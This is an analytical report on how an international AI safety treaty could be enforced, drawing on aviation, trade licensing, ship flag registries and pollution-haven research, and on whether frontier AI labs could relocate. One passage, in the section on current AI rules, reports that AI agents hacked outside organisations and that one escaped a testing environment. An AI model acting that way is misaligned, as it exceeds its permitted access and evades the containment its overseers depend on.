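# International treaty models for enforcing a shared AI safety standard across borders

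## What a treaty must do to enforce an AI safety standard

In an international AI safety treaty, states would promise one another to hold developers of advanced AI to a common set of safety requirements. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026. States do have similar treaties for aircraft, endangered species and travel documents, some of them many decades old. Most claims about enforcing an AI treaty are therefore inferred from those cases or from the design of proposals.

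Such a treaty would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Developers train these models with very large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and processing power. Lawmakers often use compute to decide which models to regulate, because a developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run before anyone knows what the model can do.

### From treaty to inspector

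A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It does not usually bind companies directly, and no world police force exists to enforce it against them, so states enforce it through domestic law. After a state joins the treaty, its legislature writes the treaty's duties into that law. A regulator, which is a public body with legal power to inspect, license or fine, then applies the law to companies within the state's jurisdiction, and customs and border officers apply it to whatever crosses the border. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and conduct. It is mostly territorial, although states extend it by regulating what foreigners sell in their markets.

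The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules, requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can protest, withhold the benefits they owe it in return, or go to a tribunal if the state has accepted its jurisdiction, but all of these remedies are slow. The Convention also exempts non-parties, states that have not joined a treaty, from that treaty's duties unless they consent to them.

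An AI developer would rarely deal with the treaty directly. It would deal with a national inspector applying a national statute, so a lot would depend on whether that inspector exists and has a budget. The European Union's experience is not encouraging, even though the EU has a common court and executive, which no AI treaty is likely to have. Its AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to set up their national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a single point of contact for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai.

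### Four jobs inside "enforcement"

Enforcing a treaty involves at least four tasks: setting a standard, checking compliance, imposing consequences and dealing with countries that have not joined. A regime can do one of these well and another badly.

A standard is a set of requirements specific enough for an inspector to test against. An AI treaty would need a shared minimum standard that every participating state agrees to meet or exceed in its own law. To get one, states would have to do more than agree on principles. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a policy dialogue in which one speaker described a sequence that starts with public debate and moves through principles, regulation, and technical standards that show how to implement the regulation, before ending with assurance and certification. A certificate is a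 statement by a regulator, or a body the regulator trusts, that a particular product, company or person has met the standard.

When one step in enforcing a standard is late, the steps that depend on it are delayed too. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to show conformity were not ready, so legislators postponed the main deadline by 16 months, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Participants in the dialogue also worried that harmonised rules drift towards the weakest standard that every state will accept. Letting states exceed the minimum only partly solves this, because it protects states that want stricter rules but does not raise the minimum.

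Under a treaty, a regulator checks the developer, and somebody has to check the regulator, because otherwise the other members have only its word that the inspections took place. Existing AI law has barely settled how to check developers. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, compared nine frontier AI frameworks, six of them US state bills. It found broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them, but no agreement on whether an outsider must verify any of this. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement, California's removed theirs before the final vote, and Illinois kept one.

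Penalties must also apply to both companies and governments. A regulator can fine a company or order a model off the market. A government that fails to regulate won't impose these penalties, so treaty members have to penalize the government itself, usually by withdrawing a benefit such as trade or the recognition of its certificates.

A treaty must also deal with countries that don't join. A developer that dislikes the standard might move to one of them and serve the world from there, which would make that country a regulatory haven. One of the two leading AI powers, the United States or China, could also stay out, so talks between them may matter more than the number of countries that sign. Several proposals would create a new international body to take on some of these four jobs, but they differ considerably over which ones.

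### Three older regimes

Aviation certification is based on the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its members accept one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the requirements behind them meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO also audits governments' ability to supervise their airlines and manufacturers, which makes aviation the best model for checking compliance.

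Trade licensing requires a government permit for a single import or export, or for a class of them. Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, customs officers can stop a shipment of listed animals or plants that lacks the right permit. Trade licensing is therefore strongest at imposing consequences for violations. It also has some influence on countries outside the treaty, because their shipments to member countries need comparable documents.

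Passports are the best example of setting a standard. They follow a common technical specification, also from ICAO, so a border officer in one country can read and test a document from almost any other, friendly or not. But the officer can learn little from a genuine passport about how carefully the issuing office checked the applicant, and a certificate for an AI model could have the same weakness.

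### The AI rules that bind in December 2026

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the existing laws. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists these stages, including changes from a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model providers since August 2025. A new ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

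On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier AI. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

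Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is based in a third country. The first requests therefore went to leading providers around the world, according to remarks by the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reported in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

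That same link to the market may limit the Act's reach. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. In the OpenAI case, the agent had escaped a testing environment. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the most advanced frontier AI law now in operation has a gap before release, when a developer may have a dangerous model but no customers for it. Enforcement also depends on finding out about incidents, and Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

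In the United States, the binding frontier safety rules come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual independent audit is where Illinois goes significantly further than the other two states. The audit requirement does not begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

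New York has something close to an entry condition. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay an assessment to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. These state laws could be short-lived, because the White House has urged Congress to override them. The federal government's June 2026 scheme for examining models before release is voluntary.

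China regulates generative AI mainly through administrative measures. The central one, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, has applied since August 2023 and covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China can have a service from abroad blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they largely don't cover internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

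The only binding international treaty on AI in general is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is not yet in force. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatures to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

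The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so even in force it would not be a frontier safety standard. But it does show how a treaty becomes domestic law. It lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and the declarations in the Dutch database already differ, though the treaty is not yet in force. The EU will apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors directly, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

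| Rule | Applies from | Reach abroad | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Any provider placing a model on the EU market | AI Office of the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No territorial clause; courts generally presume that state law stops at the border | State attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
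| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Developers whose models are accessible to users in the state | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China, including from abroad | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
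| Council of Europe convention | Not in force | Depends on each party's implementing law | Each party, through its own law |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the Illinois law covers effectively every major frontier developer in the world. So on paper, several governments already claim authority over the same few companies. None of these laws makes market entry depend on how well a developer's home government supervises it, which is the question a treaty would have to answer.

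### One model, two sets of duties

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, then sells it in both Paris and San Francisco. The EU's threshold for its most demanding tier is 10²⁵, so in Paris the developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's threshold is 10²⁶, so in San Francisco the model does not count as a frontier model, and SB 53 places no obligations on the developer for it. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above 10²⁶, according to figures cited by CSIS. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher.

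Suppose the developer then trains a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for both laws to apply, and thieves copy its weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, without hurting anyone. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. On that wording, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. If someone had been injured, it would have had 15 days to do so.

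The maximum penalties also differ widely. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation.

California is laxer than the EU on some points, but not on developers' internal use of their models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months, while lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies at that stage.

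A developer can obey both laws by following the stricter one at each point, and large companies may well find that simplest. A government has the harder task of deciding whether compliance with another government's law is good enough. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California designate a federal rule on incident reporting as "substantially equivalent" to its own, or stricter. A developer may then comply with the federal rule instead, but the state must revoke the designation if the equivalence ends. The clause covers only federal rules, so a report to the AI Office in Brussels would not satisfy California's reporting requirement.

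## When activity moves to the laxest state

A company that finds a safety law expensive can sometimes carry on the regulated activity in another country. If enough companies do this, the strict states lose the activity, along with its jobs and tax revenue, and their legislators come under pressure to relax the rules. For about a century, shipowners have avoided laws at home by registering their ships abroad. In 1922 an American line transferred two liners to Panama's register so it could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Today more than half of the world's merchant tonnage sails under the flags of states that let foreigners register ships.

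### What makes a state a haven

A regulatory haven is a state that attracts a mobile activity by regulating it more weakly than other states do, while much of the harm falls abroad. The activity has to be able to move. An owner can change a ship's registration with paperwork, for example, but can't relocate a copper mine. The savings from weaker rules also have to be large enough to make moving worthwhile. Finally, the harm has to fall largely on other countries, because a state that suffers its own accidents will probably tighten its rules eventually. When a Liberian-registered tanker spills oil off Brittany, Liberian voters lose very little. Lightly supervised banking centres and states that sell citizenship attract foreign customers in much the same way.

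A state may look like a haven when it wants to enforce the standard but lacks the inspectors, lawyers or computer systems to do it. In 2017 the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that about 73 vessels were fraudulently using its flag, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a page from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The Congolese government had not offered those ships anything. Training and better records would help a state in that position, while penalties would mostly punish it for being defrauded.

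Other states have different but adequate rules. One country might require an annual audit by an outside firm, while another might post its own inspectors inside companies. If both methods catch the same faults, a company that picks the cheaper one is not evading the standard, and other states should probably accept its certificate.

These distinctions are harder to draw in practice, partly because governments have reasons to blur them. A haven can claim that it lacks resources or has a different regulatory philosophy, and a government protecting its own industry can call a competent rival a haven. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, where companies seek out weak rules, and fragmentation, where they face many incompatible ones. Lancieri thinks clubs of like-minded countries may harmonise their AI rules, but expects national rivalry to work against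 this.

### A test for relocation

Whether a firm moves depends on four quantities. Let C be the compliance cost the firm would save each year by moving. M is the cost of moving, spread over the years the firm expects to stay away. F is the yearly profit the firm earns outside the haven, and s is the share of that profit it would lose because other states close their markets to it. The firm moves if

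C > M + sF

Suppose, with invented yearly figures, that a firm would save 80 in compliance costs, pay 30 to move and earn 400 in foreign profit. If other states close off a share s of that profit, the firm moves when 80 > 30 + 400s, or when s is less than one eighth. If they close off 10 percent, moving costs the firm 70 and it still gains 10 by going. If they close off 15 percent, moving costs it 90 and it stays. The strict states therefore need to control only a little more than an eighth of what this firm earns abroad.

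That result depends heavily on F. A firm with the same costs and only 40 in foreign profit would move even if every other market shut it out, because it would lose 40 and save a net 50. Closure also has to be likely. If the firm expects only a one-in-four chance that the strict states will notice and act, they would have to threaten half of its foreign profit to deter it equally.

The inequality leaves out the damage the firm does to other people, so a move that saves the firm 10 and costs its neighbours 1,000 easily passes the test.

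Governments can act on each of the terms. They can make moving more expensive, for instance with an exit tax, or close markets. They can also shrink C by applying their standard to the activity wherever the firm is based, so the firm saves less by leaving. Shipping regulators came to rely heavily on this last method.

### How ships came to choose their regulators

No state has territorial jurisdiction on the high seas, so the law assigns each ship to the state that registers it, called the flag state. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lets each state set its own conditions for registration and requires it to exercise effective control over the ships it accepts. The Convention also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define the term. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this requirement is meant to make flag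 states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot challenge a registration because the link is missing.

Some countries run closed registries, which accept only ships with ties to the country through ownership or crew. Others run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and which critics call flags of convenience. Raghunandan and Wickenden (2025) explain in *Flags of inconvenience*, a study for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, that owners like open registries for their lower fees, lighter regulation and fast certification, and that the states running them earn income from the business. In 1986 governments adopted a UN convention on ship registration, which needed 40 states with a quarter of world tonnage to enter into force. It had fifteen by March 2020 and is still not in force.

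The resulting market is very concentrated. At the start of 2026 the world fleet could carry about 2.5 billion deadweight tons, a measure of cargo capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Liberia had 447 million tons on its register, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45 percent of the total. Most of the owners are elsewhere. Greek companies own the most capacity, 397 million tons, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by the German shipping institute ISL. ISL puts the ten largest open registries' share of the global merchant fleet at 55 percent.

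In the relocation test, M is close to zero for a ship. If other states had done nothing, almost any saving would have justified the switch.

### Inspecting ships in port

In March 1978 the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz*, registered in Liberia and owned by an American oil company, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its cargo along the coast. European maritime authorities had just agreed on a modest scheme for checking working conditions on foreign ships. The public outcry pushed them into a broader one that also covered safety and pollution, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*. Fourteen countries signed the new agreement, known as the Paris MoU, in January 1982.

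The agreement left registration unchanged and relied on ships having to come into port, where the coastal state has jurisdiction. An officer of that state boards a foreign ship and first checks its certificates. If the officer has clear grounds to think that the ship does not match its certificates, or that the crew can't carry out basic safety procedures, a more detailed inspection follows. The officer can order repairs and, if a fault is clearly hazardous, detain the ship until the owner fixes it. The owner pays for an inspection that leads to a detention, and loses income while the ship is in port. IMO's *Port State Control* describes these inspections as a "second line of defence", because the flag state keeps the main responsibility. Nine regional schemes now exist, and the US Coast Guard runs its own.

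A "no more favourable treatment" clause covers ships whose flag states have not joined a convention. Section 2.4 of the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* requires inspectors to treat these ships no more leniently than ships from parties. An owner whose ship needs to use European ports therefore can't avoid, say, the international rules on air pollution from ships by registering it in a country that never ratified them. The director of the Isle of Man's registry, quoted in SuperyachtNews' *No more favourable treatment*, called the concept "the absolute building block to safe shipping". The clause makes compliance with the convention a condition of using the port, but does not bind the non-party state itself.

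Inspectors can't check every ship thoroughly, so the Paris authorities also grade flag states. They count inspections and detentions over three years for each flag with at least 30 inspections, and compare the result with a fixed yardstick of 7 percent. With N inspections, a flag at the yardstick would have 0.07N detentions. To allow for luck, the authorities draw a band around that number:

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

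A flag with fewer detentions than the bottom of the band goes on the white list, one above the top goes on the black list, and those in between are grey. Panama had 5,731 inspections, which gives a band from 369 to 433. It had 338 detentions, so it is white. The Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), lists 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black for 2023 to 2025. A selection, with the rates worked out from its counts, looks like this:

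| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

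The grading is lenient. Panama gets the best grade even though its rate is well above the regional average of about 4 percent. The Paris authorities plan to introduce a new method in July 2027.

A flag's bad grade costs shipowners money. Under the memorandum as it stood in 2019, a ship with a grey-listed flag faced a ban from the region's ports after more than two detentions in 24 months. For a black-listed flag the window was 36 months, so old detentions counted against the ship for longer. A first ban lasted at least three months and a second twelve. A ship can only qualify as low-risk, and so face less frequent inspections, if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has shown that it underwent an IMO audit. So an owner's treatment in Rotterdam depends partly on how well the government of Comoros or Liberia does its job. An AI treaty would need a similar link between a company's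 treatment abroad and its home government's record.

The large open registries, at least, now look respectable. The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade body for shipowners, grades flags on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that none of the five largest open registries has more than one possible negative mark. The Chamber's members use these flags, so it is not a neutral judge, but the Paris lists support its assessment. In *Flagging Standards*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre attributes the improvement to exclusion: states, international organisations and private groups denied low-standard ships some of the advantages of global trade, which put pressure on open registries to raise their standards. She also found that traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat, so the two groups converged.

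Liberia is a doubtful case today under the definition above. It still attracts foreign owners with low costs, and an accident would still mostly hurt other countries, but its ships' record in European ports is close to average. Comoros and Cameroon fit the definition much better.

Recent detention figures are less encouraging. Paris inspectors detained ships in 4.18 percent of their 16,474 inspections in 2025, up from about 3 percent in 2019 and 2020. They found at least one fault in 60 percent of inspections and banned 19 ships. The Paris MoU could not identify a particular kind of fault behind the rise. In the Black Sea, detentions rose to 9.07 percent of the number of ships inspected in 2025, the highest rate since the authorities there introduced their New Inspection Regime, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. In the Asia-Pacific region,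 the rate fell again but remains above its pre-pandemic level, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* (2026).

Detention rates are hard to interpret. Inspectors deliberately pick risky ships, so a rising rate could mean worse ships or better targeting. The Asia-Pacific authorities treat the strong correlation between detention rates and falling casualty rates, summarised in *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, as proof that inspections work. The correlation is some evidence, but newer ships would lower both rates even without inspections.

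### Ships that stay out of port

Port inspectors can't check a ship that never enters a member's port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships may pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping at a port. Many of the ships that worry European governments belong to the "shadow fleet", ageing tankers with obscure owners that carry Russian, Iranian or other sanctioned oil. Their recent history shows how owners respond as governments stop them from using one flag after another.

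After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ordinary open registries took in many of the tankers carrying its oil. Western governments then sanctioned individual ships and pressed the registries to drop them. Panama, among others, tightened its requirements, and ships moved to registries with little maritime history. Raghunandan and Wickenden found six registries that had never flagged a Russian oil vessel before the invasion but together had 162 shadow vessels by September 2025. They also counted 134 ships that changed flag within three months of a sanctions listing, and 85 that changed at least twice within six months.

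Many other ships sailed under false flags, which means they registered with a fake registry, kept using a registration that had ended, or broadcast a false identity. France detained one such tanker, the *Boracay*, in October 2025. It was using Benin's flag, and investigators had found a fraudulent website selling Benin registrations. The number of shadow vessels under false flags rose from 15 in December 2024 to a peak of 101 in October 2025, according to Raghunandan and Wickenden and CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026). A falsely flagged ship's insurance is void, so coastal taxpayers could have to pay for any spill.

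A false flag also makes a ship legally stateless, and Article 110 of UNCLOS allows warships to board a vessel on the high seas if they have reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality. European states began to use this power, and by the end of June 2026 the number of false-flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet had dropped to 45. But many ships had moved to Russia's own registry, which grew from 280 vessels to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026. CREA found that 87 percent of the ships that joined in that period were already under sanctions.

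*Under the Russian Flag* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, notes that the Russian flag is real, so it removes the best legal ground for boarding. But the flag doesn't make the ships safer. After an explosion in March 2026, the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* drifted through the Mediterranean for more than a month, carrying 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas. Russia mounted no salvage operation, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the ship.

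The IMO's database listed 587 ships under false flags worldwide in November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). The IMO approved guidelines in April on checking owners and keeping records, but registries don't have to follow them (Professional Mariner, *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags*). Governments are also targeting sellers of false flags, and in November the United States sanctioned a network accused of running fake registries for Iran's shadow fleet (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran’s Shadow Fleet*). Sanctioning a legitimate registry's operator seems to have worked at least once. CREA reports that registrations of shadow vessels in Comoros collapsed after the EU and UK sanctioned the company behind its registry.

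Activity also moves to the laxer states among those that enforce. Between December 2024 and August 2026, several European states, chiefly France and Sweden, carried out or attempted 18 interventions against tankers. After Sweden detained several ships, tanker traffic increased near the German coast. *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), attributes the shift to uneven enforcement and concludes that the campaign has made the trade more expensive without reducing it for long.

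This is weaker evidence about safety rules than it first appears. Of the 290 tankers that broadcast fraudulent flags in early 2026, 88 percent had links to Western sanctions, according to data from the maritime analysts Windward cited in Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. Most of these owners were evading sanctions, and a safety rule such as a fire-door requirement would probably not have led them to use a fraudulent flag. The case does show a limit of exclusion. A tanker already shut out of strict markets has no profit there to lose, so sF is zero and the threat of further closure has no effect. A government that wants the cargo moved can then supply the flag itself.

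### Do polluting factories move?

Economists have long studied a similar question about factories. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that dirty industries will move from countries with strict environmental laws to countries with weak ones. A milder version, the pollution haven effect, predicts only that stricter rules will shift some production abroad.

A 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little evidence that environmental regulation had much effect on the competitiveness of American manufacturers. Later work found clearer effects by following particular industries over time. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), by Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, examined American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986 and found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most.

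The recycling of old car batteries is an unusually direct case. The United States cut its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the previous level from 2009. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that battery recycling then shifted to Mexico, and that more babies were born underweight near Mexican recycling plants. Mexico met only two of the three conditions for a haven, because the harm fell on its own people. Its government therefore had a reason to tighten the rules, whereas Liberia had no such reason when the harm fell on Brittany.

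Ederington, Levinson and Minier offered an explanation for why more factories don't leave in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005). For most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs, so they would save little by moving. The industries with the largest pollution-control costs also tend to be the hardest to move. Levinson (2009) found that American manufacturers cut their pollution mainly by changing their technology, and that moving dirty production abroad played at most a minor role.

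The averages are not reassuring for a treaty that covers an activity both costly to regulate and easy to move. Shipping was such an activity, and the studies of steel and cement have little bearing on it.

### Strict markets that raise standards elsewhere

Companies sometimes respond to a strict market by meeting its standard everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called one version of this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law lets California apply for permission to set its own limits on car emissions, and other states may copy them. The market was too large for carmakers to ignore. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits towards California's, and companies that had already paid to meet the stricter rules had less reason to object.

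Vogel contrasted this with Delaware, where many American companies incorporate because they like its corporate law, wherever they do business. A company can change its legal home by filing papers, but a carmaker that wants to sell cars in California has to meet the state's standards. Shipping combines both arrangements. An owner can choose a ship's flag as a company chooses Delaware, but the ports the ship visits can still enforce standards on it, much as California does with cars.

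Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a larger case in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect* and a later book. In her account, the European Union can set standards for companies worldwide when five conditions hold:

- The EU market is too large for the company to give up.
- The EU has regulators able to write and enforce the rules.
- It chooses rules stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules attach to something that can't easily leave, such as European consumers.
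- The company finds it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to run separate versions.

The last condition often fails. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft and Facebook both stayed in the European market and obeyed the law there. Microsoft also extended the law's main privacy rights to customers around the world, but Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which put them outside the law's reach.

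A strict market's influence abroad also depends on whether a rule concerns a product or how a company makes it. A customs officer can test a car's exhaust but can't tell from a steel beam how much smoke the mill produced. Strict markets therefore have more trouble raising production standards abroad, unless they send inspectors or trust someone else's. Much of an AI safety standard would concern production, because it would cover how a developer trains, tests and guards a model before selling access to it.

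### When one haven is enough

How much damage a haven does depends on how the harm adds up. Suppose that 100 tankers each cause one unit of damage a year if they follow a safety standard and five units if they don't. Without a treaty the total is 500, and with full compliance it is 100. If five tankers register in a haven and ignore the standard, the total is 95 + 25, or 120, so the treaty still achieves 95 percent of the possible reduction. Even if half the fleet left, the total would be 300, which is bad but well below 500.

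Other harms depend on the weakest participant. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. Water comes in at the lowest point, so if nineteen landowners build to three metres and the last stops at one, the island is protected only to one metre and the nineteen have wasted most of what they spent.

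Infectious disease works somewhat like this. In 2003 parts of northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination, and the virus then spread to about twenty countries that had got rid of it. With smallpox, no country could safely stop vaccinating until health workers had found and stopped every remaining chain of infection, so a country that did nothing would have kept all the others at risk.

AI would probably cause some harms that a country can prevent within its borders and others that it can't, though this is a judgement from analogy. An unfair hiring system hurts the people who apply through it, so a country that bans such systems protects its own applicants even if its neighbour allows them. But suppose a developer in a lax state publishes an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can copy and run, and that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Safeguards on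 other models would do little to stop that amateur.

For harms like that, the relocation test is much harder to pass. A treaty has to work for every developer capable of building the dangerous model, not just 95 percent of firms. That includes any developer that earns almost nothing abroad and any whose government is willing to pay its costs.

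## Where AI havens could form

A frontier AI developer can split its activities between countries. It employs people at a headquarters, trains models in data centres, sells access over the internet and uses its models internally. Some developers also publish their models' weights. A haven could attract one of these activities without the others, much as a ship can be registered in Liberia while its owner stays in Athens.

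No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters to escape a safety law, so arguments about AI havens are mostly forecasts. The most useful evidence comes from 2026, when the US government clashed with a leading American developer and a European government tried to attract the company.

### Headquarters and staff

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so they could probably leave only if the US government let them. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that it wouldn't. Redwood thinks a company trying to escape American control would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. The president could block most of that without Congress's approval.

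AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and the president can change what those regulations restrict. Moving a controlled chip out of the United States counts as an export even if its owner keeps it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve such a transaction. Violating either law is a crime, so banks, cloud providers and shipping firms that helped a developer leave would risk prosecution too. A frontier developer couldn't leave secretly, because it would need to move millions of chips and smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Employees could still leave with their savings, but Redwood doubts that they would remember enough to compete.

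The argument has weak points. Washington may be less determined than Redwood assumes, since it has allowed chip sales to China and American data-centre projects in the Gulf. Redwood answers that chip sales enrich American companies and that the government can stop them later but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. A developer could also move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres, although the US government could then cut off its compute. Over several years, the location of new chips matters more than that of old ones, and Taiwan makes most new chips. But the chipmakers depend on American equipment and software, which gives Washington influence over their customers. Gradual staff departures look hardest to prevent. Washington did not stop former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers from founding the French developer Mistral.

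Critics also doubt that export controls cover model weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated even access to a model as something it could control. It ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order, following a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. The episode is good evidence that the executive will use these powers against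 a leading developer at short notice, but much weaker evidence that the courts would uphold them.

Potential hosts have little to offer a frontier AI lab. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written after the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that no US ally could poach one outright. Anthropic had around a million chips coming online through a single Amazon project, while the EU's public AI computing facilities had roughly 57,000 in total. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would not operate before 2028. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and no foreign stock market could match the American one.

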